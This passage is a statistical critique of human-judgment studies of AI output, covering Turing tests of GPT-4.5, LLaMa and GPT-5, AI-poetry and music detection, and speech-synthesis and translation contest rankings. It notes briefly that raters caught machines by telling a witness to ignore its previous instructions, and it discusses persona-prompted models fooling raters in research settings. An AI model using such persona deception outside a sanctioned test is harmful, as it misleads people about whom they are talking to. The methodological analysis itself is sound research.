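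*Reversing Bonferroni* (2021) proposed this method for conclusions that require several significant results. If a researcher will claim an effect only when two independent tests are both significant at the 0.05 level, the chance of a false claim when neither effect exists is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The researcher can therefore use a looser threshold for each test and gain power. The paper recommends this only with a preregistered plan, which Jones and Bergen had.

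Their central claim is different because it requires results that are *not* significant. Halving the p-values makes it harder for a machine to pass, which works against their own conclusion. An ordinary Bonferroni correction is usually the cautious option, but here it would have been lenient because it would have made it harder to show that raters could identify the machines.

The halving also explains why the paper gives LLaMa's one-sided p-value with undergraduates as 0.08, when the counts give 0.17. Several other p-values are exactly 0.50 because the machine won more than half its games and a p-value close to 1 was halved. Separately, the paper misprints z for the test of whether LLaMa's win rate with undergraduates is *above* 50%. It gives −0.193, which is the size of the standard error, but the counts give −0.96, which fits the printed p-value of 0.83.

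GPT-4.5's win rates in both populations, and LLaMa's with Prolific workers, are the main positive results, and they would be significantly above 50% even after a Bonferroni correction for all 24 tests. Correction matters more for LLaMa without a persona, which beat ELIZA among Prolific workers (p = 0.016). If the ten comparisons with ELIZA are treated as a family, that result is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (threshold 0.025) but not under Holm's (0.0083).

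### Winning more often than people

Raters chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, so its result doesn't require inferring anything from a null result. However, a machine that raters choose this consistently may not be indistinguishable from a person. Reversing every verdict in those games would have correctly identified the human 73% of the time. As with SH, the gesture system that scored below chance, a result this far from 50% means that the raters were responding to a real difference.

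*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform humans and the best possible score is 50%. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) likewise describes the test as measuring indistinguishability, not misidentification. On that reading, GPT-4.5 would fail an equivalence test because its score is too high. With undergraduates, even the lower end of its 95% interval is about 60%.

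Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might well win more often because of how they write, and nobody would conclude that the other was a machine. Raters compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AIs behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen add that human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

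Which side is right depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is deception, it is enough that raters fail to identify the human, and GPT-4.5 clearly meets that standard in five-minute conversations. But its win rate of 73% is evidence against the stronger claim that its conversations resemble those of people.

### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Five minutes may be too short for raters to identify a machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports a three-party test without a time limit, which GPT-4-Turbo did not pass. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, so this result does not show that it failed because raters had more time. But in an exploratory analysis of the five-minute studies, raters were more accurate against LLaMa in longer games (p = 0.0125).

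Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study in which every game lasted 15 minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| Machine | Wins | Win rate (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 | 59% (51 to 67) |
| LLaMa, persona | 84 of 151 | 56% (48 to 63) |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 17% (11 to 26) |

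GPT-5's win rate is above 50% with p = 0.023, or 0.05 after correction, reported as marginally significant. An exact binomial test gives 0.027, which doubles to 0.055, so whether the result is significant at the 5% level depends on the method. But a machine can pass without winning more than half its games. The one-sided limits for both models rule out that these raters found the human in 60% of games or more. LLaMa's 90% interval runs from 49% to 62%, so it passes the non-inferiority test that it failed with undergraduates. It still fails the full equivalence test, this time because its true win rate could be above 60%.

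The paper concludes from the results that the earlier findings were not an artifact of time pressure. That is reasonable for the finding that the models pass with Prolific workers, but it is less clear that the extra time made no difference. LLaMa's win rate with Prolific workers was 65% after five minutes and 56% after fifteen, and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −2 to 20 points. The study also did not include undergraduates, who had been better at finding the human in the five-minute games.

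### Differences that raters miss

Even a well-run equivalence test would show only that a particular group of raters could not tell the difference on average, and some individuals might do much better. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* checks for this by calculating a separate d' for each participant. Jones and Bergen could not do this because each rater met a given machine only once. They found that raters were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few raters tried this, and those who did may have been more skillful anyway.

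Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate two reasons why raters might fail to tell machine text from human text: the texts may not differ, or they may differ in a way that raters do not use. The researchers collected written answers to questions about short stories from people and from GPT-5, showed raters one of each, and asked them to pick either the human answer or the AI answer. Since raters had to choose one of two answers, bias here meant favoring the first or the second position.

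People had a d' of 0.77 when looking for the AI answer and only 0.27 when looking for the human one. GPT-5 scored above 2.0 on both tasks, and a simple statistical model using features such as typos and punctuation identified the source with about 93% accuracy. The texts therefore contained plenty of information about whether a person or an AI wrote them, but the human raters used very little of it. These were short written answers, not conversations, and Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, which encourages slang, would probably remove some of the clues.

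A different judge can also do worse. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same transcripts as their human readers, and it was significantly less accurate.

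## Poems and music, where judgments are not independent

In the Turing tests, each rater had a fresh conversation with the machine. Studies of poems and songs usually show the same few works to many people, and each person judges several of them. As with the shared gesture clips, people who judge the same work may make the same mistake for the same reason. Statisticians call such judgments clustered. According to *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, ignoring clustering generally makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. In the extreme case, where everyone in a cluster gives the same answer, a hundred answers provide no more information than one.

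### A small difference in a large study

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked people to tell poems by ChatGPT-3.5 from poems by ten well-known poets. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, each of the 1,634 participants read five poems by one randomly assigned poet and five ChatGPT imitations of that poet. They made 16,340 judgments of 100 poems, or about 163 per poem, and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

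If all the judgments were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/16,340), or 0.39 percentage points. The score would be 8.7 standard errors below 50%, with a p-value far below one in a billion.

This test against chance also compares two conditions. Everyone read equal numbers of real and imitation poems, so a score 3.4 points below 50% means readers called ChatGPT's poems human 6.8 percentage points more often than the poets' own. If the standard error is too small, both conclusions look more certain than they are.

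### The design effect, for readers and for poems

The design effect, used earlier for shared gesture clips, comes from adding up variances. Suppose a cluster contains m judgments, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ², plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their mean:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

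The first factor is the variance for independent judgments, and the second is the design effect. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20 in practice.

Each reader judged ten poems, so m is 10 for clustering by reader. A smaller study, *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026), gives a rough estimate of ρ. In it, 50 humanities students and graduates each judged six poems, three by established Israeli poets and three by GPT-4 after a seven-month "poetry workshop". Readers' individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 21.9 points, while independent guesses would give 20.4. The ratio of the variances is about 1.15, which with m = 6 implies a ρ of about 0.03. With m = 10, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.03 = 1.27.

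For clustering by poem, m is about 163. Near 50%, a single judgment has a variance of 0.25, so ρ is the variance of the poems' true accuracies divided by 0.25. If those accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 and the design effect is 1 + 162 × 0.04, or about 7.5. A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, people judged whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written a response, and their accuracy on the ten responses to the first five vignettes ranged from 39% to 78%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

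| Assumption | Design effect | Standard error, points | 95% interval for 46.6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judgments | 1 | 0.39 | 45.8% to 47.4% |
| Clustering by reader, ρ = 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.44 | 45.7% to 47.5% |
| Clustering by poem, ρ = 0.04 | 7.5 | 1.07 | 44.5% to 48.7% |
| Both | 7.8 | 1.09 | 44.5% to 48.7% |

The two correlations are almost the same size, but the one for poems matters far more because so many people judged each poem. The score is still significantly below 50% (p ≈ 0.002), though the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the 16,340 judgments were independent.

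The evidence could be weaker still, because poems also cluster by poet. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a critique of the study, Davis (2024) points out that ChatGPT's imitations of a given poet strongly resemble one another. All five Eliot imitations, for example, contain the word "city" or "cityscape". If true accuracy also varied from poet to poet with a standard deviation of 5 points, a sample of ten poets would add 5/√10, or 1.6 points, of uncertainty. The total standard error would be about 1.9 points, and the result would no longer be significant.

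### Why more readers cannot replace more poems

With a million readers, Porter and Machery would have learned almost exactly how recognizable those 100 poems were. But if recognizability has a standard deviation of 10 points across poems, the average for 100 randomly chosen poems typically differs from the average for all such poems by 10/√100, or 1 point, and adding readers would not reduce that difference.

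The table below keeps ten poems per reader and allows only for clustering by poem, with ρ = 0.04.

| Readers | Poems | Judgments | Standard error if independent | Standard error with clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,634 | 100 | 16,340 | 0.39 | 1.07 |
| 16,340 | 100 | 163,400 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| 1,634 | 1,000 | 16,340 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Using ten times as many poems halves the standard error, even with the same total number of judgments, whereas using ten times as many readers barely reduces it. The number of poems also limits statistical power. If readers' true accuracy across all such poems were 48%, a study of 100 poems could detect the difference from 50% only about half the time, even with unlimited readers.

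Adding readers can make a faulty analysis more misleading, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking when the true one does not. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging studies in which the stimuli differed moderately in their effects. With 16 participants and 64 stimuli, allowing for those differences reduced the standardized effects by an average of 17%. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, the average reduction was 67%.

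Westfall and colleagues also note that the ordinary analysis is correct if no two participants have any stimuli in common. This is seldom practical with professionally made materials. A generative system can easily produce a new poem for every reader, but the human poems would still have to come from a large anthology.

### From a hundred poems to "AI-generated poetry"

If the claim is only about these 100 poems, clustering by work does not matter, as with the 29 gesture segments, and the standard error of 0.44 points is about right. But the study's title is about AI-generated poetry in general, so it matters how the researchers chose the poems.

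Porter and Machery asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five, whatever their quality. The poems are therefore a fair sample of what that prompt produced at the time, but not of what other prompts or later models would produce. Tohar and colleagues picked 18 of 30 generated poems to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics, so their result applies to output that a person has selected.

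With so few works, one odd item can affect the result. Davis found that one of the "AI" poems was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers who said a human had written it were marked wrong. If every reader gave that answer, dropping the poem would raise accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the standard error calculated by treating the judgments as independent.

The result also depends on which human poems were used. Readers mistook Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" for AI more often than any other human poem, and Smithsonian magazine suggests that some participants took the complexity of real poetry for machine incoherence. More accessible poets might have caused this mistake less often. Davis also shows that a rule based on a few rhyme schemes and stanza forms correctly sorts about 88% of the poems into human and AI. The study is therefore better evidence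 of what mostly inexperienced readers notice than of whether the poems are indistinguishable.

Repeating a study with new works is a better test of whether its result generalizes than adding more readers of the old ones. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) showed 126 Czech speakers 16 poem excerpts each, from a set of 32. Half were stanzas from published poems, and half were GPT-4.5's unedited continuations of the same poems. Accuracy was 45.8%, close to Porter and Machery's figure despite the different language, poets and model.

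Accuracy was 40.2% for modern poems and 51.4% for nonsense verse, so a study with a different mix of genres could have found overall accuracy above or below 50%. The published 95% interval for overall accuracy, 43.3% to 48.3%, is slightly wider than independent judgments would give, presumably because Marklová and colleagues allowed for differences between readers. Their regression model has random effects for readers but none for poems. Each excerpt had 63 judgments, and if judgments of the same poem were correlated with the same ρ of 0.04, the interval would run from about 41.6% to 50.0%.

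### A youth orchestra and songs from Reddit

A large effect can remain significant after correction for substantial clustering, even in a small study. Yan (2024), in *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, tested Jukebox, an open-source music generator, with 32 members of a local youth orchestra. Each heard 16 excerpts, eight by people and eight by Jukebox, and judged whether a person or Jukebox had composed each one. They were right in 337 of 512 judgments, or 65.8%.

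If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be about 61.7% to 69.9%. But m is 16 for respondents and 32 for excerpts, so with the same correlations as before, the combined design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.03 + 31 × 0.04 = 2.7, and the interval widens to about 59% to 73%. The score is then 4.6 standard errors above chance, while Porter and Machery's is 3.1 below it, although their study had 32 times as many judgments. Some of the Jukebox excerpts had obvious flaws, and one respondent complained of singing in a language that nobody speaks. The finding also covers only one orchestra and eight Jukebox excerpts.

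*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer system than Jukebox: Suno, a commercial service that generates music from text prompts. The study paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent human artists. The analysis covers 1,232 answers from 308 listeners, who each judged four pairs. Two of each listener's pairs were random combinations of ten songs, and the other two came from a fixed set of ten pairs in which the songs sounded alike. Listeners could say that the first song, the second, both or neither was AI-generated, or that they could not tell.

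Among answers that picked one song, 53% were right for random pairs, which did not differ significantly from chance, and 66% were right for similar pairs (p < 10⁻⁹). Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity causes listeners to do better.

The difference between similar and random pairs calls for caution because its p-value depends on whether the regression includes effects for individual listeners and song pairs. The paper's appendix reports a p-value of 0.0005 without those effects and 0.0999 with them. The estimate hardly changes (0.58 and 0.61 on the log-odds scale), but its standard error, recalculated from the p-values, rises from about 0.17 to 0.37. The paper still counts the result as significant, at the 10% level.

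The larger standard error is the right one for a claim about similarity in general. The two sets of pairs contain different songs, so the similar pairs might have been easier for some other reason, such as a few Suno songs with unnatural vocals. Randomizing the order of the pairs does not remove that possibility. A better design would pair each AI song with both a similar and a dissimilar human song.

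The test against chance has the same weakness. Listeners picked one song in about 350 answers on similar pairs, so 66% is about six standard errors above 50% if the answers are independent. If clustering inflates this standard error as much as it did in the regression, 66% is only about 2.7 standard errors above 50%. Listeners can probably do better than chance on similar pairs, but the evidence comes from just ten such pairs.

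### Analyses that allow for raters and works

The simplest adjustment is to average each rater's judgments and treat the averages as the data. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, did this for 187 people, who distinguished human from AI texts with 57% accuracy. Averaging by rater accounts for repeated judgments by the same person but not for differences between texts. Averaging by work, the remedy for shared gesture clips, accounts for differences between works but not for repeated judgments by the same person.

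An analyst can allow for both kinds of dependence by resampling whole raters and whole works. For the Jukebox study, a computer would draw 32 respondents with replacement, then eight human and eight Jukebox excerpts with replacement. It would keep every judgment that a drawn respondent made of a drawn excerpt, counting repeats, and record the share of correct answers. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these shares gives the interval. Resampling single judgments, as in the captioning example, would wrongly treat them as independent. Resampling both raters and works tends to give slightly wide intervals, but a bootstrap is not very dependable with only eight excerpts of each kind.

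A mixed-effects regression with crossed effects estimates the two kinds of variation directly. For right-or-wrong answers, the model is

log-odds of a right answer = b + r + w

Here b is the overall level, r is how much better or worse a particular rater does, and w is how much easier or harder a particular work is. The values of r and w come from two bell curves centered on zero, whose widths the model estimates. The effects are "crossed" because each rater judges several works and each work has several raters. Testing whether b = 0 compares the raters with chance, since log-odds of zero correspond to 50%. To compare systems, the analyst adds a term for the system. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends such models and shows that ignoring either raters or stimuli can bias the results substantially.

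*Confidence without consensus?* uses this model for reviewers who judged human and AI abstracts in urology. Tohar and colleagues also used it, and estimated effectively zero variation between readers and between poems. This is weak evidence that the poems were equally recognizable, because each had only about eight judgments and a ρ of 0.04 could easily have gone undetected. But with so few judgments per poem, that correlation would have added only about 13% to the standard error.

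These methods usually make significance harder to reach. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how the same raters behave across items raised p-values and increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result.

Pairing two systems' ratings by rater and prompt can recover some of the precision lost in between-system tests, as pairing by picture did for the captions. However, one system may happen to have produced better works for those prompts, so the study still needs enough prompts.

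### Correcting p-values that are already too small

A correction for multiple comparisons assumes that each p-value is valid on its own. Suppose an analyst tested each of Porter and Machery's ten poets separately against chance, and the true accuracy across all possible poems were exactly 50% for every poet. Each test would cover ten poems with about 163 judgments per poem, so with ρ = 0.04 the design effect for poems would again be 7.5.

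Treating the judgments as independent would make the standard error about 2.7 times too small and raise the false positive rate at the 0.05 level from 5% to about 47%. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers the threshold to 0.005, but about 31% of tests would still pass it, so on average three of the ten poets would wrongly appear to differ from chance. Holm's method and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure never reject fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so they would produce at least as many false positives.

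Comparing the poets with one another would not help, because the standard error of a difference between two poets' scores would be too small by the same factor. About 23% of the 45 pairs would pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011, giving about ten false positives on average. A stricter correction could remove some of these false positives, but it would also miss real differences, and the false positives would return if more readers were added. The analyst has to account for the clustering first and then correct the resulting p-values.

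## Speech synthesis and translation contests, where every pair of systems is tested

Organizers of speech synthesis and machine translation contests want to know which entries are best, so they need to compare systems with each other rather than with chance. Raters usually score each output on a scale, and no point on the scale corresponds to guessing. Someone who clicked at random on a five-point scale would average 3, but an average above 3 doesn't show that a voice is better than any other voice. A full ranking requires a test for every pair of systems.

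### How listeners judge the Blizzard voices

The Blizzard Challenge has compared speech synthesizers since 2005. The organizers give every team the same recordings of a speaker, each team builds a synthetic voice from them, and one large listening test covers all the voices. (The GENEA organizers' all-pairs tests follow the same plan.)

*Le Challenge Blizzard 2023* (Perrotin, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes an edition of the Blizzard Challenge on French speech. To judge quality, listeners heard one clip at a time and rated it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The average of these ratings is the mean opinion score (MOS). Before starting, listeners heard one sentence from ten systems so that they would know the range of quality and use the whole scale. In separate tests, listeners rated how closely each voice resembled the original speaker, or typed out the words they heard.

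For years the organizers ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on every pair of systems and applied a Bonferroni correction, following Clark, Podsiadlo and colleagues (2007) in *Statistical analysis of the Blizzard Challenge 2007 listening test results*.

To see how the signed-rank test works, suppose ten listeners rate voices X and Y. Two of them give X two points more than Y, four give it one point more, two give both the same rating, and two give X one point less. The analyst sets aside the two ties and ranks the other eight differences by size, ignoring their direction. The six differences of one point share ranks 1 to 6, so each gets 3.5. The two differences of two points share ranks 7 and 8, so each gets 7.5. The ranks in favor of X add up to 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 7.5 = 29, and those in favor of Y to 7. If the voices are equally good, each difference is equally likely to favor X or Y. Of the 256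 possible combinations of directions, 22 give Y a total of 7 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 22/256 = 0.17.

### 21 conditions and 210 pairs

The main quality test in 2023 compared 18 teams' voices, two benchmark systems and natural speech. These 21 conditions form 210 pairs. The organizers kept the ratings of 361 listeners, after removing two who had used only one or two of the five points on the scale.

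The organizers call a difference significant at p < 0.01, so with a Bonferroni correction for 210 pairs, each p-value must be below 0.01/210, or about 0.00005. Earlier organizers also tested pairs within particular groups of listeners. Testing every pair separately among speech experts, paid listeners and volunteers would take 630 tests.

Perrotin and colleagues changed the method in 2023 because they consider Bonferroni too strict for so many tests, and because ratings with only five possible values produce many ties, which weaken a rank-based test. In the example above, the analyst discarded two of the ten comparisons and had only two distinct ranks for the rest. The new method, an ordinal regression, models the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 and includes random effects for listeners and sentences, much like the crossed-effects model for poems.

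This deals with the ties and with repeated judgments, but not with the number of pairs. The organizers' slides present the full model as needing only a single test, which is true for testing whether the systems differ at all. The organizers still compared every pair afterward to find out which ones differ.

Their complaint about Bonferroni is also only partly fair. Tukey's method controls the FWER exactly when testing all pairs of equally precise averages. With 20 voices at the 0.05 level, it requires two averages to be 3.54 standard errors of their difference apart, compared with 3.65 for Bonferroni and 1.96 for an uncorrected test. Nearly all the strictness therefore comes from trying to avoid any false positives among 190 pairs, and switching from Bonferroni to Tukey's method would recover very little of the lost power.

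*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) considers well-chosen pairwise tests sufficient and warns that a Bonferroni correction can hide real differences. This advice is reasonable for a paper that compares two or three voices. But in a contest with 210 pairs of equally good conditions, uncorrected tests at the usual 0.05 level would produce ten or eleven false positives on average.

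A strict correction also makes it easier to claim that a voice is as good as a human one. Partly for this reason, such claims, like those in the Turing tests, need an equivalence test. Microsoft's entry to the 2021 edition, described in *DelightfulTTS* (2021), was significantly more natural than every other system and not significantly different from natural speech. With the 2023 numbers and a Bonferroni correction, a voice could score four standard errors below natural speech and still not differ from it significantly.

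### A second round for the best voices

The 2023 organizers followed the quality test with a more sensitive one. They grouped the voices by how strongly the pairwise comparisons separated them, and used the second test on the top group, which contained three teams' voices. Listeners heard the same sentence in every voice and rated the voices together on one screen, each from 0 to 100.

*The DeepZen Speech Synthesis System for Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023), by one of the teams that reached this round, explains that the first test was not enough because the two benchmarks scored so low that the best systems' scores were all close together near the top of the scale.

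The second round had five conditions (three teams, one benchmark and natural speech) and so only ten pairs, which raises Bonferroni's threshold at the 0.01 level from about 0.00005 to 0.001. The test was also smaller and more selective. The organizers kept 47 of 63 listeners, dropping those who gave the hidden natural recording less than 80 on average. They also picked the 20 sentences on which the voices differed most by an automatic measure. Using these sentences makes differences easier to detect, but the gaps between voices may be larger than they would be on ordinary sentences.

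The ranking can also depend on who listens. Speech experts rated differently from other people in all the quality and similarity tests, and they also ordered the voices differently in the side-by-side rounds. Only 39 of the 361 listeners in the main quality test were experts, so the overall result mostly reflects the ratings of non-experts.

### What a common scale adds

A verdict on a pair of systems shows which is better, but not by how much. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Statistical Speech Waveform Synthesis* (Merritt, Putrycz and colleagues, 2018) compared four conditions at Amazon: natural recordings, a neural network that generates the sound wave directly, a hybrid system that joins snippets of recorded speech, and an older statistical synthesizer. Fifty listeners rated them side by side from 0 to 100, and another fifty then repeated the test.

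| Condition | Mean, first group | Mean, second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Neural network | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| Hybrid | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| Statistical | 45.5 | 47.6 |

In both groups, all six pairs differed significantly at the 0.01 level after a Holm correction. Those results alone would only rank the four conditions. The means also show that the neural network scored only 3 or 4 points above the hybrid system but more than 20 points below the recordings.

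Perrotin and colleagues warn against taking such distances too literally. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordered categories, so in their view nobody should write that a system "closes half the gap to natural speech". A 0-to-100 scale on which listeners rate systems side by side comes closer to measuring distance, though listeners may not treat ten points at the top as equal to ten points in the middle.

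A system with a higher average over all sentences can also do worse on one type of sentence. When reading out spellings, the neural network scored 45.3 and the hybrid system 57.8, but only 10 of the 200 test sentences were spellings. If they had made up a little over a quarter of the test, the hybrid system would have come out ahead overall, so the significant overall result applies only to Amazon's particular mix of sentences.

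### Ratings depend on the other systems in the test

A voice's mean rating can vary between tests. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started from an earlier test of 187 systems, many of them from past Blizzard Challenges. Of the 17,391 pairs of systems, 13,068 differed significantly after a Bonferroni correction. Among the 11 highest-rated systems, however, only two of the 55 pairs did.

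They then ran four new tests, each with roughly the top half of the systems from the previous test, and counted how many pairs among the same top 11 systems differed significantly.

| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Significant pairs among the top 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 187 | 304 | 2 |
| 93 | 128 | 11 |
| 46 | 256 | 17 |
| 23 | 384 | 25 |
| 11 | 384 | 25 |

Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the increase to listeners' habit of using the whole scale, whatever they hear. Nobody gave a top-11 sample the lowest rating in the large test, but listeners gave that rating many times when they heard only the top 11.

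The tests also differed in other ways. Fewer systems mean fewer pairs and a milder Bonferroni correction, and the paper does not state how many tests each correction covered. In the smallest test, the 384 ratings per system came from only 24 people, so one listener's preference for a voice could affect 16 ratings. The test of 93 systems is the best evidence for the paper's explanation. Each listener rated only two samples per system, and each system had fewer than half as many ratings as in the original test, yet the number of significant pairs rose from 2 to 11. The change in the correction is too small to explain that increase.

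One system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge scored 1.28 points lower in the smallest test than in the original one. Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that its original ranking may have been unreliable, but sampling error probably explains little of the drop. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, the mean of 304 independent ratings has a standard error of about 0.06 points.

Adding better systems to a test can also hide a difference between older ones. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) added four newer systems to a selection from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. According to Cooper and Yamagishi's summary, three older systems kept their order but each lost a full point, and a difference between two of them was no longer significant.

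Published mean scores from different tests are therefore a poor basis for comparing systems. Cooper and Yamagishi illustrate this with Tacotron 2, a speech synthesizer that scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study.

### From pairs to clusters in translation contests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest with a separate ranking for each language pair. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), 36 teams took part in 2025. The organizers could not afford to have people judge every entry, so they used automatic scores to select systems for human evaluation, typically 18 per language pair. Raters then used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking the errors in each translation and giving it an overall score.

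Eighteen systems form 153 pairs, too many for most readers to take in. WMT rankings therefore usually group the systems into clusters. The analyst orders the systems by average score and draws a line wherever every system above it significantly beats every system below it. The systems between two lines form a cluster and count as tied.

In this invented example, the difference between any two of six systems, P to U, has a standard error of one point. Two systems differ significantly if they are at least 1.96 points apart without correction, or about 2.94 points apart with a Bonferroni correction for all 15 pairs. The last two columns give the range of ranks that each system could hold. Its best possible rank is just below all the systems that significantly beat it, and its worst is just above all those it significantly beats.

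| System | Score | Possible ranks, uncorrected | Possible ranks, Bonferroni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 84.0 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Q | 82.6 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| R | 81.3 | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| S | 78.9 | 4 | 3–5 |
| T | 76.5 | 5–6 | 4–6 |
| U | 75.0 | 5–6 | 5–6 |

Without correction, the systems form three clusters: P, Q and R; S alone; and T and U. P does not differ significantly from Q, nor Q from R, but P beats R by 2.7 points (p = 0.007). A lack of significant difference is not transitive, because two gaps too small to detect can add up to one large enough to detect. P and R share a cluster only because Q lies between them, so a reader who treats the cluster as a tie will miss the difference.

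This problem arises wherever the lines are drawn. If a cluster may contain only systems that do not differ significantly from one another, Q belongs in one cluster with P and in another with R, so the clusters overlap. Listing each system's possible ranks keeps the information that P and Q can be first but R cannot.

A new entry can also merge clusters without changing any existing score. A system that scored 80.1, for example, would be 1.2 points from both R and S. The line between R and S would disappear, and P would share a cluster with S despite scoring 5.1 points higher.

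### What a correction does to the clusters

Correction has a much larger effect on these clusters than on the number of significant pairs.

| Correction | Significant pairs of 15 | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 12 | 3 |
| Holm | 10 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 9 | 1 |

After the Bonferroni correction, only three pairs lose significance, but two of them, R against S and S against T, had separated the clusters. All six systems then form one cluster, even though P is nine standard errors ahead of U. The number of clusters in a ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless the organizers state whether they corrected the tests.

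Uncorrected clusters are safer than the number of tests suggests, because a line is drawn between clusters only if every comparison across it is significant. If all 18 systems in a contest were equally good, 153 uncorrected tests would give between seven and eight false positives on average, but the chance of a false line would be well under 5%. The risk is greater when a contest contains many close pairs. If the 18 systems formed nine pairs of equally good systems, with large gaps between the pairs, each pair would have a 5% chance of being split by a false line, and the chance of at least one false line would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A Bonferroni correction for all 153 comparisons would be far stricter than necessary, reducing that chance to about 0.3%.

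The number of clusters also depends on how people rate. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares three sets of human judgments of the same eight translation systems, using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test (also called the Mann-Whitney test). It counts clusters using the raters' overall scores and using scores computed from the errors they marked.

| Judgments | Clusters by overall score | Clusters by marked errors |
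| --- | --- | --- |
| Original WMT ratings | 2 | 4 |
| The paper's own ESA ratings | 6 | 5 |
| The paper's new method, RATE | 7 | 8 |

The paper attributes the larger number of clusters to its methods' greater power to distinguish between systems. More clusters mean more detected differences, but they are an improvement only if they are ranked in the right order. The paper notes that different rating methods and metrics lead to inconsistent rankings.

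Translation researchers are also trying side-by-side ratings. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) has people evaluate several translations at once. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on making human evaluation easier, cites the 2026 WMT findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". Side-by-side ratings allow paired tests, but they may make each translation's score depend more on the others shown with it.

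### Three tests or forty-two

How strict a correction is depends on which tests the analyst includes in the family. *Dasheng AudioGen* (2026) presents a system that turns a text description into a ten-second audio scene, which can combine speech, music and sound effects. Twenty audio professionals compared its output with real recordings and with a pipeline that mixes the output of three specialist models. Each rater completed 35 trials, five in each of seven categories such as pure music or speech with music. In each trial, the rater heard all three versions of one scene and rated their overall quality and how well they matched the description.

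The researchers averaged each rater's scores for each system within a category and ran paired Wilcoxon tests on the 20 averages. This would normally ignore differences between items, as in the studies of poems, but here those differences are already part of the variation between raters. The researchers drew each rater's clips at random, and the 700 trials covered about 6% of a collection of 11,722, or about 700 clips, so hardly any clip can have come up twice.

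The three conditions form three pairs, and the researchers applied Holm's method to the three tests separately for each category and kind of rating. The smallest of the three p-values therefore had to be at or below 0.05/3 to be significant. The table compares this threshold with those for larger families of tests. Its last column uses the study's effect size, Cohen's d_z, which is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the raters' differences. In a paired t-test, t equals d_z × √n, which makes it easy to approximate the d_z needed to reach each threshold with 20 raters.

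| Family | Tests | Smallest Holm threshold | d_z needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One category, one kind of rating (the study's choice) | 3 | 0.0167 | 0.59 |
| One category, both kinds of rating | 6 | 0.0083 | 0.66 |
| All categories, one kind of rating | 21 | 0.0024 | 0.78 |
| All categories, both kinds of rating | 42 | 0.0012 | 0.85 |
| The same, plus tests on all categories combined | 48 | 0.0010 | 0.86 |

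With the study's choice, each of the 14 families has up to a 5% chance of containing a false positive. If no condition differed from any other and the families were independent, the chance of at least one false positive across all 14 would be 51%. The families are not independent, because the same raters judged every category, so the true figure would differ somewhat.

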